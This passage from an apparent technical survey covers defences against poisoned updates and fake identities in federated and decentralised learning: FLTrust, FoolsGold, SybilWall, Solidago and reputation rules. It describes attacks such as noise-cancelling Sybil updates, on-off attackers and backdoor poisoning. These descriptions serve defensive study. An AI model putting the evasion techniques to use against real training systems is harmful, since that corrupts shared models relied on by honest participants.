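Clients that train on wrong labels can produce these partly aligned updates. *FoggyTrust*, an extension of FLTrust that scores clients within small groups, did better against attackers who manipulate updates directly, but the gains didn't carry over to label flipping on two image datasets. *FoggyTrust* (2026) attributes this to updates trained on flipped labels being plausible and consistent with one another. It also notes that scoring 10 clients at a time instead of 100 leaves less room for error.

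### The theorem

Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the trained model $\theta_t$ and the best possible model $\theta^*$, which they state for any number of malicious clients:

$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|\le(1-\rho)^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|+\frac{12\alpha\Delta}{\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as training goes on, leaving only the second. The quantity $\Delta$ reflects the noise in the reference data. It falls with the square root of the number of reference examples and rises roughly with the square root of the number of parameters.

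The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl and has a single lowest point. Its slope must change smoothly, and extreme values must be rare. The reference data and every client's data must be independent samples from the same distribution. Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, and phone users with different habits produce data with different distributions.

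Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that training converges. The proof fixes a step size for which $\rho$ is negative, so the bound grows with every round, and no other step size makes $\rho$ positive. A tighter proof can't fix this, because training can diverge even in a simple case. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from the best model, the reference data are perfect and all the clients are malicious. With the proof's step size of 0.5, the clients can all send the same update, with a cosine of 0.2 to the server's update. Each round then increases the distance from the best model by about 2.5%. To guarantee convergence, FLTrust needs a limit on either the malicious clients' share of the total trust or the angle between an accepted update and the server's.

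### The experiments of 2021

The case for FLTrust therefore rests on its experiments, which are now more than five years old. Cao and colleagues tested it on five image-classification tasks and one task that used phone sensor data from 30 people to identify whether they were walking, sitting or lying down. Two of the image tasks used handwritten digits, with the data spread evenly over the clients in one and unevenly in the other. The remaining three used images of clothing, everyday objects and tissue samples from cancer patients. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious, and the server had 100 reference examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

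They compared FLTrust with plain averaging and three forms of robust aggregation. Krum uses only the single update that is closest to its neighbours. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and the median takes the middle value. Krum and the trimmed mean had the advantage of knowing exactly how many clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the everyday-objects task, where random guessing gives an error rate of 0.90, the results were:

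| Method | Error, no attack | Error, worst untargeted attack | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.16 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Krum | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| FLTrust | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Krum does badly here even without an attack, because it uses only one client's update in each round. When the digits were spread evenly across clients, an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error from 0.10 to 0.90, while FLTrust's stayed at 0.04.

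The backdoor figures are weaker evidence for FLTrust than they appear. The malicious clients multiplied their updates by the number of clients, 100 here, to dominate the average. FLTrust resizes every update, which cancels the multiplication, so an attacker who knew the defence would try a different attack.

Cao and colleagues designed an adaptive attack, but only to damage overall accuracy. The attacker knew everything, including the server's update and every honest client's. Starting from an attack on the trimmed mean, the attacker made small random changes to the malicious updates and repeatedly moved them in whatever direction did the most harm to FLTrust's average. With 60% of the clients malicious, FLTrust's error on the evenly spread digits was still 0.04, the same as plain averaging without an attack. FLTrust withstood up to 60% malicious clients on the clothing and everyday-objects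 tasks, and about 40% on the phone data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. The later comparison with robust aggregation covers subsequent tests of several defences against newer attacks.

They also removed parts of FLTrust one at a time, on the unevenly spread digits:

- With only the 100 reference examples and no clients, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.05 for the full method. The clients' data are worth having even if some clients are malicious.
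- When updates with a negative cosine kept their negative weight, the error rose to 0.28 without an attack and to 0.90 or more with one.
- Without resizing, the error stayed below 0.10 except under the attack with enlarged updates, which raised it to 0.94. Shrinking long updates without stretching short ones worked almost as well as the full method.
- When the server's own update joined the average with a score of 1, the adaptive attack raised the error to 0.94.

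The last result is surprising, since the server's update is the only one that is certainly honest. Cao and colleagues attribute the variant's weaker performance to the small reference set, because it makes the server's update noisy, and giving that update full weight reduces the share of the honest clients. That doesn't seem enough to explain a jump to 0.94, so a builder who wants to include the server's update should test its effect separately.

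### Backdoor clients with positive trust scores

In *Federated Art Chase*, a summer school report, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested FLTrust in a setting closer to current practice, where a company trains a model centrally and uses federated learning only to adapt it. They trained an image model to recognise ten kinds of sketch with 97.5% accuracy, then let ten clients adjust only its last layer for 50 rounds. The server kept 1,000 examples from the central training as reference data.

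Each malicious client added a small white pattern to 20% of its sketches and labelled those sketches "donut". They otherwise followed the protocol and didn't enlarge their updates. The table shows the malicious clients' share of the total weight and how often the final model labelled other sketches with the pattern as donuts.

| Malicious clients | Their weight, plain averaging | Their weight, FLTrust | Backdoor success, plain averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
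|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust gave every client a positive trust score in every round, so it never excluded any of them. Scores averaged 0.38 to 0.43 for honest clients and 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious ones across all the attacks tested. Four-fifths of a malicious client's sketches were clean, so most of its update pointed in a similar direction to the server's. The backdoor part of the update pointed in a different direction, which lowered the cosine similarity without making it negative.

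Backdoor success nevertheless stayed near zero until all ten clients were malicious. Backdoor success fell by much more than the malicious clients' weight did, which Perifanis and Pavlidis take as a sign that resizing the updates also helped. When every client was malicious, the trust scores could only redistribute weight among poisoned updates, and FLTrust made little difference.

With half the clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate against FLTrust rose from 3.0% after 40 rounds to 4.0% after 50, so longer training might have let the backdoor in. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested nothing between 50% and 100% malicious clients, and the protection could fail anywhere in that range. They ran each configuration once, and their attackers didn't adapt to the defence. The reference data also came from the same distribution as the test data, which favours FLTrust.

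In a second attack, malicious clients labelled circles as donuts. The effect depended on the share of circles these clients held rather than on how many of them there were. Three malicious clients, which held 64% of all the circles, caused 12.6% of circles to be misclassified under plain averaging, and FLTrust reduced this to 0.8%. Five malicious clients, which held only 21% of the circles, had no effect with either method.

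### Choosing, sizing and protecting reference data

Both methods require someone to collect a trusted dataset. *SpectralKrum* (2025), which proposes a defence without one, argues that a server coordinating many user devices often has no labelled data, and that acquiring some undermines the privacy federated learning is meant to provide. This objection is strongest for private material such as messages or medical records. But Cao and colleagues point out that Google created a trusted dataset for next-word prediction by having its employees type on its Gboard keyboard. A company that trains a model centrally before adapting it can also keep some of the central training data for this purpose, as in the sketch experiment.

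The reference data should resemble the whole task. Cao and colleagues tested what happens when too many of the examples come from one class. On CIFAR-10, where an even split gives each class 10%, the error rates were:

| Share of reference data from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

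At 60%, FLTrust is almost as accurate as normal until someone attacks it, so good accuracy in ordinary use doesn't prove that the reference data are adequate. *XFED* (2026) found the same pattern on a dataset of purchases, then used an even mix in all its other tests of FLTrust. The defence could withstand the attacks considered with an even mix, so published results obtained this way may be too optimistic for a company whose reference data come from its own staff.

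Cao and colleagues tried trusted datasets of 50 to 500 examples on the unevenly spread digits and found that 100 were enough, with slight gains beyond that. That is about ten examples per digit, on an easy task with ten equally common classes. Covering rare groups takes more, because a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 1% of users, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 examples. If the group is missing, the server has no direct evidence about attacks on it, and the group's honest members may get low scores, a problem discussed in the section on testing. Deliberately including examples from each important group takes less work than enlarging a random sample.

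An attacker who can alter the reference data controls the trust scores. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand poisoned reference data, which could come from the internet or from an insider. They recommend having employees create and label the data. Because the set is small, a builder can have two people check every example independently and can record who changed what.

Keeping the reference data secret also helps, though a defence shouldn't depend on it. FLTrust withstood an attacker who knew the server's update exactly. Secrecy matters more when the learner scores a source's data, because a source that has seen the reference examples can include copies of them to lower its discrepancy while poisoning the rest of its data. Konstantinov and Lampert describe a version for private data in which each source receives the reference data and reports its own discrepancy.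 A dishonest source could report zero, so they suggest running the calculation on hardware that can prove which program it ran. Alternatively, the learner can keep the reference data to itself and estimate the discrepancy by asking the source for a series of model updates, but a dishonest source could compute those from clean data.

Reference data also go out of date. Suppose the spam filter's reference emails date from before the fake invoices, so that "invoice attached" appears only in legitimate mail. The server's update would then lower the number for that phrase. FLTrust would give a score of zero to the 950 honest users, whose updates would raise it, and a score of 1 to the fifty spammers. The filter would learn only from the spammers, which is worse than plain averaging, where the two groups nearly cancelled out.

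The builder should therefore regularly replace part of the reference data with recent examples that staff have labelled. The choice of examples must not depend on the trust scores. If the learner adds material because highly trusted sources sent it, an attacker who has earned a high score can write the data used to score everyone else. The builder should also score the sources with both the old and the new set before switching. A sudden change in many scores means either the task has changed or someone has tampered with one of the sets, and a person should find out which before the new scores take effect.

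## Limiting the weight of many identities controlled by one attacker

A trust score limits the influence of one source, but an attacker who can open accounts freely can control many. In the spam filter example, fifty spammers with a trust score of 0.1 hardly slowed the 950 honest users down. With 475 accounts, they would cancel the honest updates completely, since 475 × 0.1 × 2 = 950 × 0.1. Cutting the score of new accounts to 0.01 only raises the number needed to 4,750. If each new account gets a score $s$ above zero, $n$ fake accounts hold $ns/(S+ns)$ of the total weight, where $S$ is the honest sources' total trust. This share approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however small $s$ is.

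FLTrust has the same problem. In the earlier example, with a server update of (1, 0) and honest updates of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), ten malicious clients each sending (3, 4) pulled the result to about (0.62, 0.65). If the ten had to share one client's weight, the result would return to (0.68, 0.24), the same as with a single malicious client. To apply such a limit, the server can guess from the clients' behaviour that they belong together, or it can tie weight to an identity that is hard to duplicate.

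### Why fake identities are hard to rule out

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on a network could tell whether two others, which it knows only through messages, are different machines. It can ask a trusted authority, test them itself, or rely on reports from identities it has already admitted.

A test of whether two identities run on separate machines has to be something that two machines can do and one can't, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit or storing two large blocks of random data. A machine with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 identities. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the attacker can pass as any number of identities by reusing the same hardware for one after another.

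Attackers can also exploit vouching. Suppose the system admits anyone for whom ten admitted identities vouch. An attacker who gets ten identities admitted can then vouch for as many more as he likes. If the honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one weak machine can present a different identity to each group of ten, so 1,000 honest participants could end up vouching for 100 identities that are all his.

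Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions that no large system can meet. But his argument is about proving that identities are distinct, and a learner doesn't need that proof if extra identities give an attacker little extra weight.

### Lowering the weight of sources that behave alike

In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh first measured how few identities an attack needs. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding the images of one digit. Malicious clients held images of 1s labelled as 7s.

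| Malicious clients | Accuracy on other digits | Accuracy on 1s | 1s classified as 7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 89.4% | 60.7% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 88.8% | 0.0% | 96.2% |

Only one honest client had any 1s, so two Sybils were enough to outvote it.

Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that Sybils with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients, whose data differ. It needs no reference data and no estimate of the number of attackers. In each round:

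1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. Single updates vary because clients train on random batches, but the sum shows what a client is steadily pushing for.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every pair of these histories, counting the parameters that matter most to the model's output more heavily. Client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client is $v_i$.
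3. It corrects for honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil. If $v_j$ is greater than $v_i$, it multiplies client $i$'s similarity to client $j$ by $v_i/v_j$.
4. Each client's score $a_i$ is 1 minus its highest corrected similarity. The server divides all the scores by the largest one, so at least one client has a score of 1.
5. It turns the score into a learning rate, which multiplies the client's update before the server adds it to the model:

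$$\alpha_i=\kappa\left(\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}+0.5\right),\qquad\text{cut off at 0 and 1.}$$

If $\kappa=1$ (the default) and the largest score was already 1, a client with a corrected similarity above 0.62 gets no weight, and one below 0.38 gets full weight.

Suppose an honest client has a similarity of 0.6 to a Sybil, and that Sybil has a similarity of 0.98 to another Sybil. The correction in step 3 reduces the honest client's similarity from 0.6 to 0.37, so the client keeps its full weight. Without the correction, its weight would be only 0.09.

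The last step matters when there are many Sybils. If 990 Sybils have a similarity of 0.99 to one another, each has a score of 0.01, and without this step they would together count for 9.9, almost as much as ten honest clients. Fung and colleagues ran an attack with 990 Sybils and ten honest clients. FoolsGold stopped it while keeping the model accurate, but the attack succeeded when they removed the last step.

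With five Sybils, the attack success rate never exceeded 2% for any pairing of true digit and false label. It stayed below 1% on both digits and faces at every level of overlap tested between the clients' data, from one class per client to an even mix for everyone. Multi-Krum, which drops the updates furthest from their neighbours and averages the rest, failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the clients, even though Fung and colleagues gave it the exact number of Sybils. The honest clients' updates varied more than the Sybils' updates, so Multi-Krum dropped the honest ones.

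These experiments left out the history and the parameter weighting by default, and the researchers tested them separately. The defence needed the history to stop Sybils that trained on one image at a time and mixed in some correctly labelled data, which makes single updates erratic.

### Attackers who vary their updates

An attacker can make Sybils look different without weakening the attack. Suppose the attacker wants two Sybils to submit the poisoned update $a$. One sends $a+\zeta$ and the other sends $a-\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is random noise. The noise cancels when the server adds the two updates. If $\zeta$ is as long as $a$ and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the two updates is zero.

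This attack succeeded on the digits when FoolsGold compared all the parameters. When FoolsGold compared only the most important parameters, fewer than a tenth of the total, the success rate fell to nearly zero. The attack works best with noise in parameters that don't matter, such as those for the black areas of the images, which FoolsGold then ignored. When FoolsGold compared only 1% of the parameters, honest clients began to look like colluders and accuracy fell.

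That fix is weaker than the result suggests. Noise that cancels does not harm the attack in the important parameters either, and every client can work out from the shared model which those are. Any number of Sybils could do this by each adding independent noise 1.3 times as long as $a$. Every pair would then have a similarity of about 0.37, just low enough for FoolsGold's formula to give them full weight. Even if the server also resized all updates to the same length, as FLTrust does, each Sybil would keep 61% of its pull.

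Fung and colleagues also designed an attacker who tracks how similar the Sybils are and sends poison only when their similarity is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for every honest client with opposing data, whereas plain averaging fails as soon as the Sybils outnumber those clients. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough Sybils and a low enough threshold can defeat FoolsGold. FoolsGold raises the number of identities an attacker needs, which helps only if creating identities takes money or effort.

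### Honest sources that are alike

FoolsGold can also penalise honest clients. In a test on network-intrusion data with one attacker, it misclassified an honest client as colluding with the attacker and reduced that client's weight. When a single client tried to plant a backdoor in the digit classifier, the backdoor failed, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model recognised 7s poorly.

In the example with ten copies of (3, 4), FoolsGold gives all ten copies zero weight, as it should. But the honest update (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to (3, 4), and still 0.92 after the correction, so that client gets zero weight too. Only (0.6, −0.8) remains, and it takes the model further off course than the attack had. Unrelated updates rarely point in such similar directions when a model has thousands of parameters, but honest clients with similar data can send updates that do.

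Dividing by the largest score can also let one unusual participant take control of the model. Suppose ten hospitals treat similar patients, and their histories all have a similarity of 0.7 to one another. Each has a score of 0.3, which the division turns into 1, so they all keep full weight. Then a newcomer joins whose history has a similarity of 0 to theirs. Its score is 1, so the division leaves the hospitals' scores at 0.3, and the last step turns those into zero, which gives the newcomer sole control of the model.

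Fung and colleagues say that FoolsGold doesn't stop a lone attacker and recommend combining it with another defence. In one test, they added Multi-Krum, set to tolerate one attacker, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five Sybils at the same time, which neither method did by itself.

FoolsGold also requires the server to see each client's update, so it can't be used with secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can infer about one user, makes the updates harder to compare. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) reports that recent defences have difficulty detecting Sybils when federated learning uses differential privacy.

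### Trust that spreads from verified accounts

If behaviour is an unreliable sign of who is behind an account, the learner can start from accounts whose owners it knows and let them vouch for others. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, developed an early form of this for file-sharing networks, where fake files were spreading. Each participant rates the others by the files it has downloaded from them, and the system scales each participant's ratings to add up to 1. If $c_{ij}$ is participant $i$'s scaled rating of $j$, the trust scores solve

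$$t_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i.$$

A rating therefore counts in proportion to the rater's own trust. The system finds the scores by starting from a guess and applying the equation repeatedly. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, using these scores considerably reduced the number of fake files.

If trust starts only with known participants, a thousand fake identities cannot create any trust by praising one another. But if some trust reaches a group that rates only its own members, the group never passes it back, and under the basic equation trust keeps accumulating there. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Solidago* that neither EigenTrust nor its variants guarantee a limit on one participant's impact.

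Solidago has run since 2023 on Tournesol, a website whose users compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. Users with an email address from an approved domain start with a trust score of 1, and everyone else starts with 0. The World Health Organization's domain would qualify, but Proton Mail's wouldn't, because anyone can easily open many accounts there.

Users can also vouch for each other. Someone who vouches for $k$ people gives each of them a share of $1/(5+k)$, and the other five shares go to nobody. Solidago repeats this step until the scores settle:

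$$T_v\leftarrow\min\left(1,\;p_v+0.8\sum_{u\text{ vouches for }v}\frac{T_u}{5+k_u}\right),$$

where $p_v$ is the starting score. A verified user who vouches for one person gives that person 0.8/6, or about 0.13. With five people, each gets 0.08. Without the unused shares, going from one person to five would cut each person's trust by 80% instead of 40%, and users would be reluctant to vouch for anyone new.

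Suppose a verified user turns malicious and vouches for thousands of fake accounts, which vouch for thousands more. The user's shares add up to less than 1, so the first layer of fakes receives less than 0.8 trust in total. The second layer receives less than 0.64, and all the layers together receive less than 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4. Hoang and colleagues prove that for any pattern of vouching, including circular vouching, a user's vouches add at most four times that user's own trust to the total.

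Trust worth four verified users is still a lot for one dishonest person to create. Replacing 0.8 with 0.5 would reduce it to that of one verified user, but would also lower the trust of a newcomer with a single voucher from 0.13 to 0.08.

A federated server could multiply FLTrust's scores by these trust scores. Suppose the two honest clients are verified and a third verified user, whom the attacker has deceived, vouches for the ten malicious clients. The malicious clients get a total trust score of 0.53, and the combined update is about (0.69, 0.15). As the deceived user vouches for more fake clients that all send (3, 4), the update moves towards (0.65, 0.43) but never passes it. With FLTrust alone, it would approach (0.6, 0.8).

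### From trust to a bounded influence on the result

Tournesol's users wanted people without any trust to have some influence. For each video, Solidago therefore adds voting rights equal to 2 plus a tenth of the raters' total trust. It raises everyone below a minimum to that minimum, which is set so that the increases add up to this amount. Nobody gets more than one vote, and private ratings count half as much as public ones.

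If twenty verified users and ten users with no trust rate a video publicly, the allowance is 4 votes and each of the ten gets 0.4 of a vote. If an attacker adds a thousand fake accounts, the allowance is still 4 votes out of 24, which limits the fakes' effect on the video's score. But those 4 votes are now split among 1,010 accounts, so each of the ten honest newcomers drops from 0.4 of a vote to about 0.004.

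The last part of the guarantee comes from how Solidago combines the ratings. In a simplified version, user $u$ gives the video a score of $x_u$ and has voting rights $w_u$, and the overall score is the $m$ that minimises

$$\frac{m^2}{2L}+\sum_u w_u\,|m-x_u|.$$

Each user pulls $m$ towards $x_u$ with a force of $w_u$, however extreme $x_u$ is, and the first term pulls $m$ back towards zero with a force of $m/L$. The forces balance when $m$ equals $L$ times the users' net pull. Changing the voting rights by a total of $\delta$ therefore moves the score by at most $L\delta$. Tournesol sets $L=0.1$ and uses a variant that favours videos with broad approval. The same bound holds for this variant.

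One full vote can move a video's score by at most 0.1, or about 10 points on the displayed scale from −100 to 100. If only fake accounts have rated a video, their two votes can move it about 20 points from zero. Even without the shared allowance, a corrupt verified user with many layers of fake accounts could have five votes, which could move the score by at most about 45 points.

The same limit applies to honest raters, so ten verified users who all love an obscure video can't raise it above 71 points. In simulations where untrustworthy users scored everything the opposite way, a small $L$ resisted them better, while a larger $L$ was more accurate when most users were trustworthy. By September 2024, Tournesol had over 10,000 active users and 190,000 comparisons. That shows the method is practical at this scale, but the evidence that it resists attackers comes from the proofs and simulations.

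### What each remedy asks of attackers and newcomers

Similarity checks let an honest newcomer join anonymously and have full weight in the first round. To evade them, an attacker mainly needs computation and extra accounts, both of which a program can supply. With vouching, the attacker needs something that a program can't easily multiply, such as an address at an approved institution or the trust of someone who has one.

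Vouching makes it harder for honest people without connections to gain trust. A newcomer to Tournesol without an approved address needs vouches from eight verified users to reach full trust, even if those users vouch for no one else, and from thirteen if each vouches for five people. Using such a scheme on phones would also give up the anonymity that plain federated averaging allows.

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only trusted certification could eliminate the attack. Someone has to check newcomers manually or in person, and the certifying authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities. Accepting only approved email domains is easier because it leaves the checking to employers and universities. Douceur warned that systems relying on such an implicit authority can lose their protection through an apparently unrelated change. For instance, if an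 approved university began to offer its students unlimited email aliases, each student could register many identities.

A builder who can verify at least some sources should therefore limit weight by identity and use similarity as a warning sign for a person to investigate. When verification is impossible, similarity checks offer some protection against careless attackers, but the builder shouldn't rely on them against an attacker who knows how they work.

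### Systems without a central server

Decentralised learning has no server to compare all the updates. Each participant, or node, trains a model, sends it to a few neighbours and averages the models it receives. An attacker can connect each Sybil identity to a different honest node, so that no honest node receives models from two of them.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023), a master's thesis, adapts FoolsGold to this setting. In its system, SybilWall, each node keeps a signed running sum of its trained models. Every round, it sends each neighbour this history and one received from another node, chosen at random with a preference for nearby nodes. A node can then detect that a neighbour's history matches that of a node several steps away. It uses the histories of non-neighbours only for comparison. It averages only its neighbours' models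 with its own, which always gets full weight. The signatures stop Sybils from altering other nodes' histories.

Comparing only nearby nodes also reduces computation. FoolsGold compares every pair of clients, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 clients and 50 million for 10,000.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest nodes on four image datasets. With an average of four Sybil connections per honest node, SybilWall and FoolsGold resisted the attacks, while most of the other methods failed. With one connection per node, SybilWall stopped label flipping, but the success rate of a backdoor rose slowly throughout training. They suggest stopping training as soon as accuracy levels off, before the backdoor becomes effective. Combining SybilWall with the median kept the backdoor's success rate low but reduced accuracy somewhat.

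Attackers did better with fewer Sybils, so SybilWall removed the advantage of having many. It doesn't stop an attacker who uses only one identity, and noise in unimportant parameters may still disguise a group of Sybils. It also assumes that every node has at least one honest neighbour and that the attacker lacks the resources to train a separate model for each Sybil. Werthenbach and Pouwelse note that click farms could have those resources.

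## Updating trust from past behaviour, and sources that turn bad

A source that has contributed before has a track record, and the simplest way to turn that record into a trust score is to count. Suppose the learner judges each contribution good or bad, for instance by comparing it with reference data. The Beta reputation score of a source with $g$ good and $b$ bad contributions is

$$s=\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}.$$

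This is the probability that the next contribution will be good, if every level of reliability seemed equally likely at the start and the source's reliability never changes. A newcomer scores 0.5, and one good contribution raises that to 0.67. The extra 1 and 2 prevent the problem described earlier, where a source whose only answer was correct gets an infinite weight. But the score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A source with 200 good contributions and 100 bad ones also scores 0.67.

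### The on-off attack

An on-off attacker violates the assumption that reliability never changes. After 20 good rounds, a source scores 21/22, or 0.95. If it then attacks in every round, its score is still 0.5 after 20 attacks and falls below that only after the 21st. A longer record of good behaviour therefore lets a source attack for longer before its score drops below 0.5.

The usual remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Before adding each new round, the learner multiplies both counts by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda=0.9$, $g$ stays below 10 however long the source behaves well. After 20 good rounds the score is 0.91, close to its maximum of 0.92, and six bad rounds bring it just below 0.5. But bad evidence loses weight too, so one good round lifts the score to 0.54. From there the attacker can alternate good and bad rounds indefinitely and keep the score close to 0.5.

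Forgetting therefore shortens the first attack but doesn't reduce how often a source can attack in the long run. With or without forgetting, the score is roughly the share of good rounds, so an attacker who is bad in just under half the rounds stays above 0.5. To change that, the learner has to count a bad round more heavily than a good one. In the last row below, each bad round counts as three.

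| Rule | Score after 20 good rounds | Bad rounds to fall below 0.5 | Good rounds to get back above 0.5 | Share of bad rounds a source can sustain at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 0.95 | 21 | 2 | 50% |
| Evidence fades by 0.9 | 0.91 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| Same, bad rounds count triple | 0.91 | 3 | 2 | 25% |

### Punishing fast and restoring slowly

The same reasoning applies to any score that rises by $u$ after a good round and falls by $d$ after a bad one. The score holds steady when the share of rounds judged bad is $u/(u+d)$. If $d$ is three times $u$, an attacker can be caught in a quarter of all rounds without losing trust over time. If the learner notices only half the attacks, the attacker can attack in half the rounds.

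If the rule is too harsh, honest sources will lose the learner's trust too. When the learner wrongly flags 5% of an honest source's rounds, $d$ has to be less than 19 times $u$ for that source to keep its trust. The ratio of $d$ to $u$ should therefore be high enough to stop the attack rate the builder fears and low enough to tolerate false alarms on honest sources. The builder needs to measure the false-alarm rate to set this ratio properly.

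*RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that lowers trust much faster than it raises it. Every client starts with a score of 1. The server deducts points as soon as it detects suspicious behaviour, adds them only after a run of good rounds, such as ten in a row, and permanently excludes a client whose score reaches zero. An attacker who is caught at least once every ten rounds can therefore never gain points. An honest client that is wrongly flagged in 5% of rounds has a 60% chance of getting through any ten rounds without being flagged. At a 20% rate the chance is only 11%, so that client would probably end up excluded too.

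In RECESS, the server tests each client by rescaling the client's last update, turning it by about 18 degrees and sending it back as if it were the combined update from all clients. An honest client's response should still move towards its own data. The attacks that RECESS targets compute their updates from other clients' updates, so their responses vary more. The server counts a response as abnormal if it points away from the test update, and deducts more from the client's trust score when the response is large. A client with unusual data can pass because the server compares its response with that client's previous update, not with other clients' updates.

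In the experiments, 20% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, a task of classifying images of everyday objects, accuracy under the attack tailored to each defence was 60% with RECESS, 46% with FLTrust and 30% with the median, compared with 66% for plain averaging without an attack. A backdoor that relied on enlarged updates succeeded 100% of the time against RECESS. When Yan and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a median, the backdoor's success rate fell to zero.

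They also tested adaptive attackers, who try to recognise the test rounds and behave well during them. On handwriting from 3,400 people, ten test rounds gave 80% accuracy against an ordinary attacker but only 35% against an adaptive one. It took 200 test rounds to get back to 80%. The model doesn't learn during test rounds, so this is a noticeable loss of training in a run of 1,500 rounds.

Yan and colleagues did not test the on-off attack. They argue that it isn't a serious threat, partly because real clients often take part only once and so have no spare rounds in which to behave well first. But the server also can't build a track record for honest clients that take part only once.

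RECESS makes each client's weight proportional to $e^{s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its score. With scores between 0 and 1, this hardly separates clients. A client about to be excluded still has 37% of the weight of a fully trusted one, so most of the protection must come from the exclusion. The rule also sets no upper limit on the score, and a client that has climbed to 4 would have 20 times the weight of one still at 1.

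### Multiplicative weights

Exponential weights come from a branch of learning theory called prediction with expert advice, where they have a strong guarantee. Each round, every source $i$ gives advice, and the learner then finds out how bad the advice was, as a loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and 1. It updates each weight by

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{-\eta\ell_i},$$

where $\eta$ sets the severity of the penalty. Suppose the learner follows one source per round, picked at random in proportion to the weights. With $N$ sources, $T$ rounds and a suitable $\eta$, its expected total loss is at most

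$$\min_i L_i+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N},$$

where $L_i$ is the total loss of source $i$. The second term limits the learner's regret, which is how much worse it did than if it had followed the best single source throughout. With 1,000 sources and 1,000 rounds the limit is 59, or about six mistakes per hundred rounds. Over 10,000 rounds it falls to about two per hundred.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, including one an attacker chose. It doesn't require an honest majority or independent sources. If 999 of the 1,000 sources collude and one is reliable, the learner still does almost as well as the reliable one.

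However, the on-off attack still works for a while. Suppose honest sources are wrong in 10% of rounds and an attacker is right in all of the first 200. With $\eta = 0.235$, which suits 1,000 rounds, the attacker then has about 110 times the weight of an honest source and can lie for 22 rounds before losing that lead. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the total number of mistakes and treats all rounds as equally important, but an attacker may need only 22 well-chosen rounds. One remedy is to redistribute a small part of the total weight equally among all sources each round, so that no source's lead can grow without limit.

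The guarantee also depends on the losses being true. If the learner measures loss by disagreement with the weighted majority, the theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that the learner will agree with the majority almost as often as the best source does. If colluders make up that majority, the best source by this measure is a colluder. RECESS has a similar weakness. It applies the multiplicative rule with measured abnormality as the loss, but a client can respond consistently to the tests and still send poisoned updates, as the backdoor result showed.

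The learner can check the truth in a random sample of rounds and scale up the losses it finds to make up for the rounds it skipped. Checking a fifth of the rounds roughly doubles the regret compared with checking every round. The sample has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew which rounds would be checked could tell the truth in those and lie in the rest.

### Testing reputation against intermittent attackers

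Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) tested FLARE, a reputation system, against clients that behaved honestly 70% of the time. FLARE combines three measurements of each federated client: how well its update fits its earlier ones, how far the update is from other clients' updates, and how regularly the client takes part and responds. Scores start at 0.5, rise by 0.05 after good behaviour and fall by 0.15 after suspicious behaviour. Clients whose scores are below a moving threshold lose influence gradually, and the server ignores those below half the threshold.

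By the earlier formula, these steps let an attacker be caught in up to 25% of rounds without losing trust. The attackers in the test were malicious in 30% of rounds, just above that limit, so their scores would have fallen by an average of only 0.01 per round even if FLARE had caught every attack.

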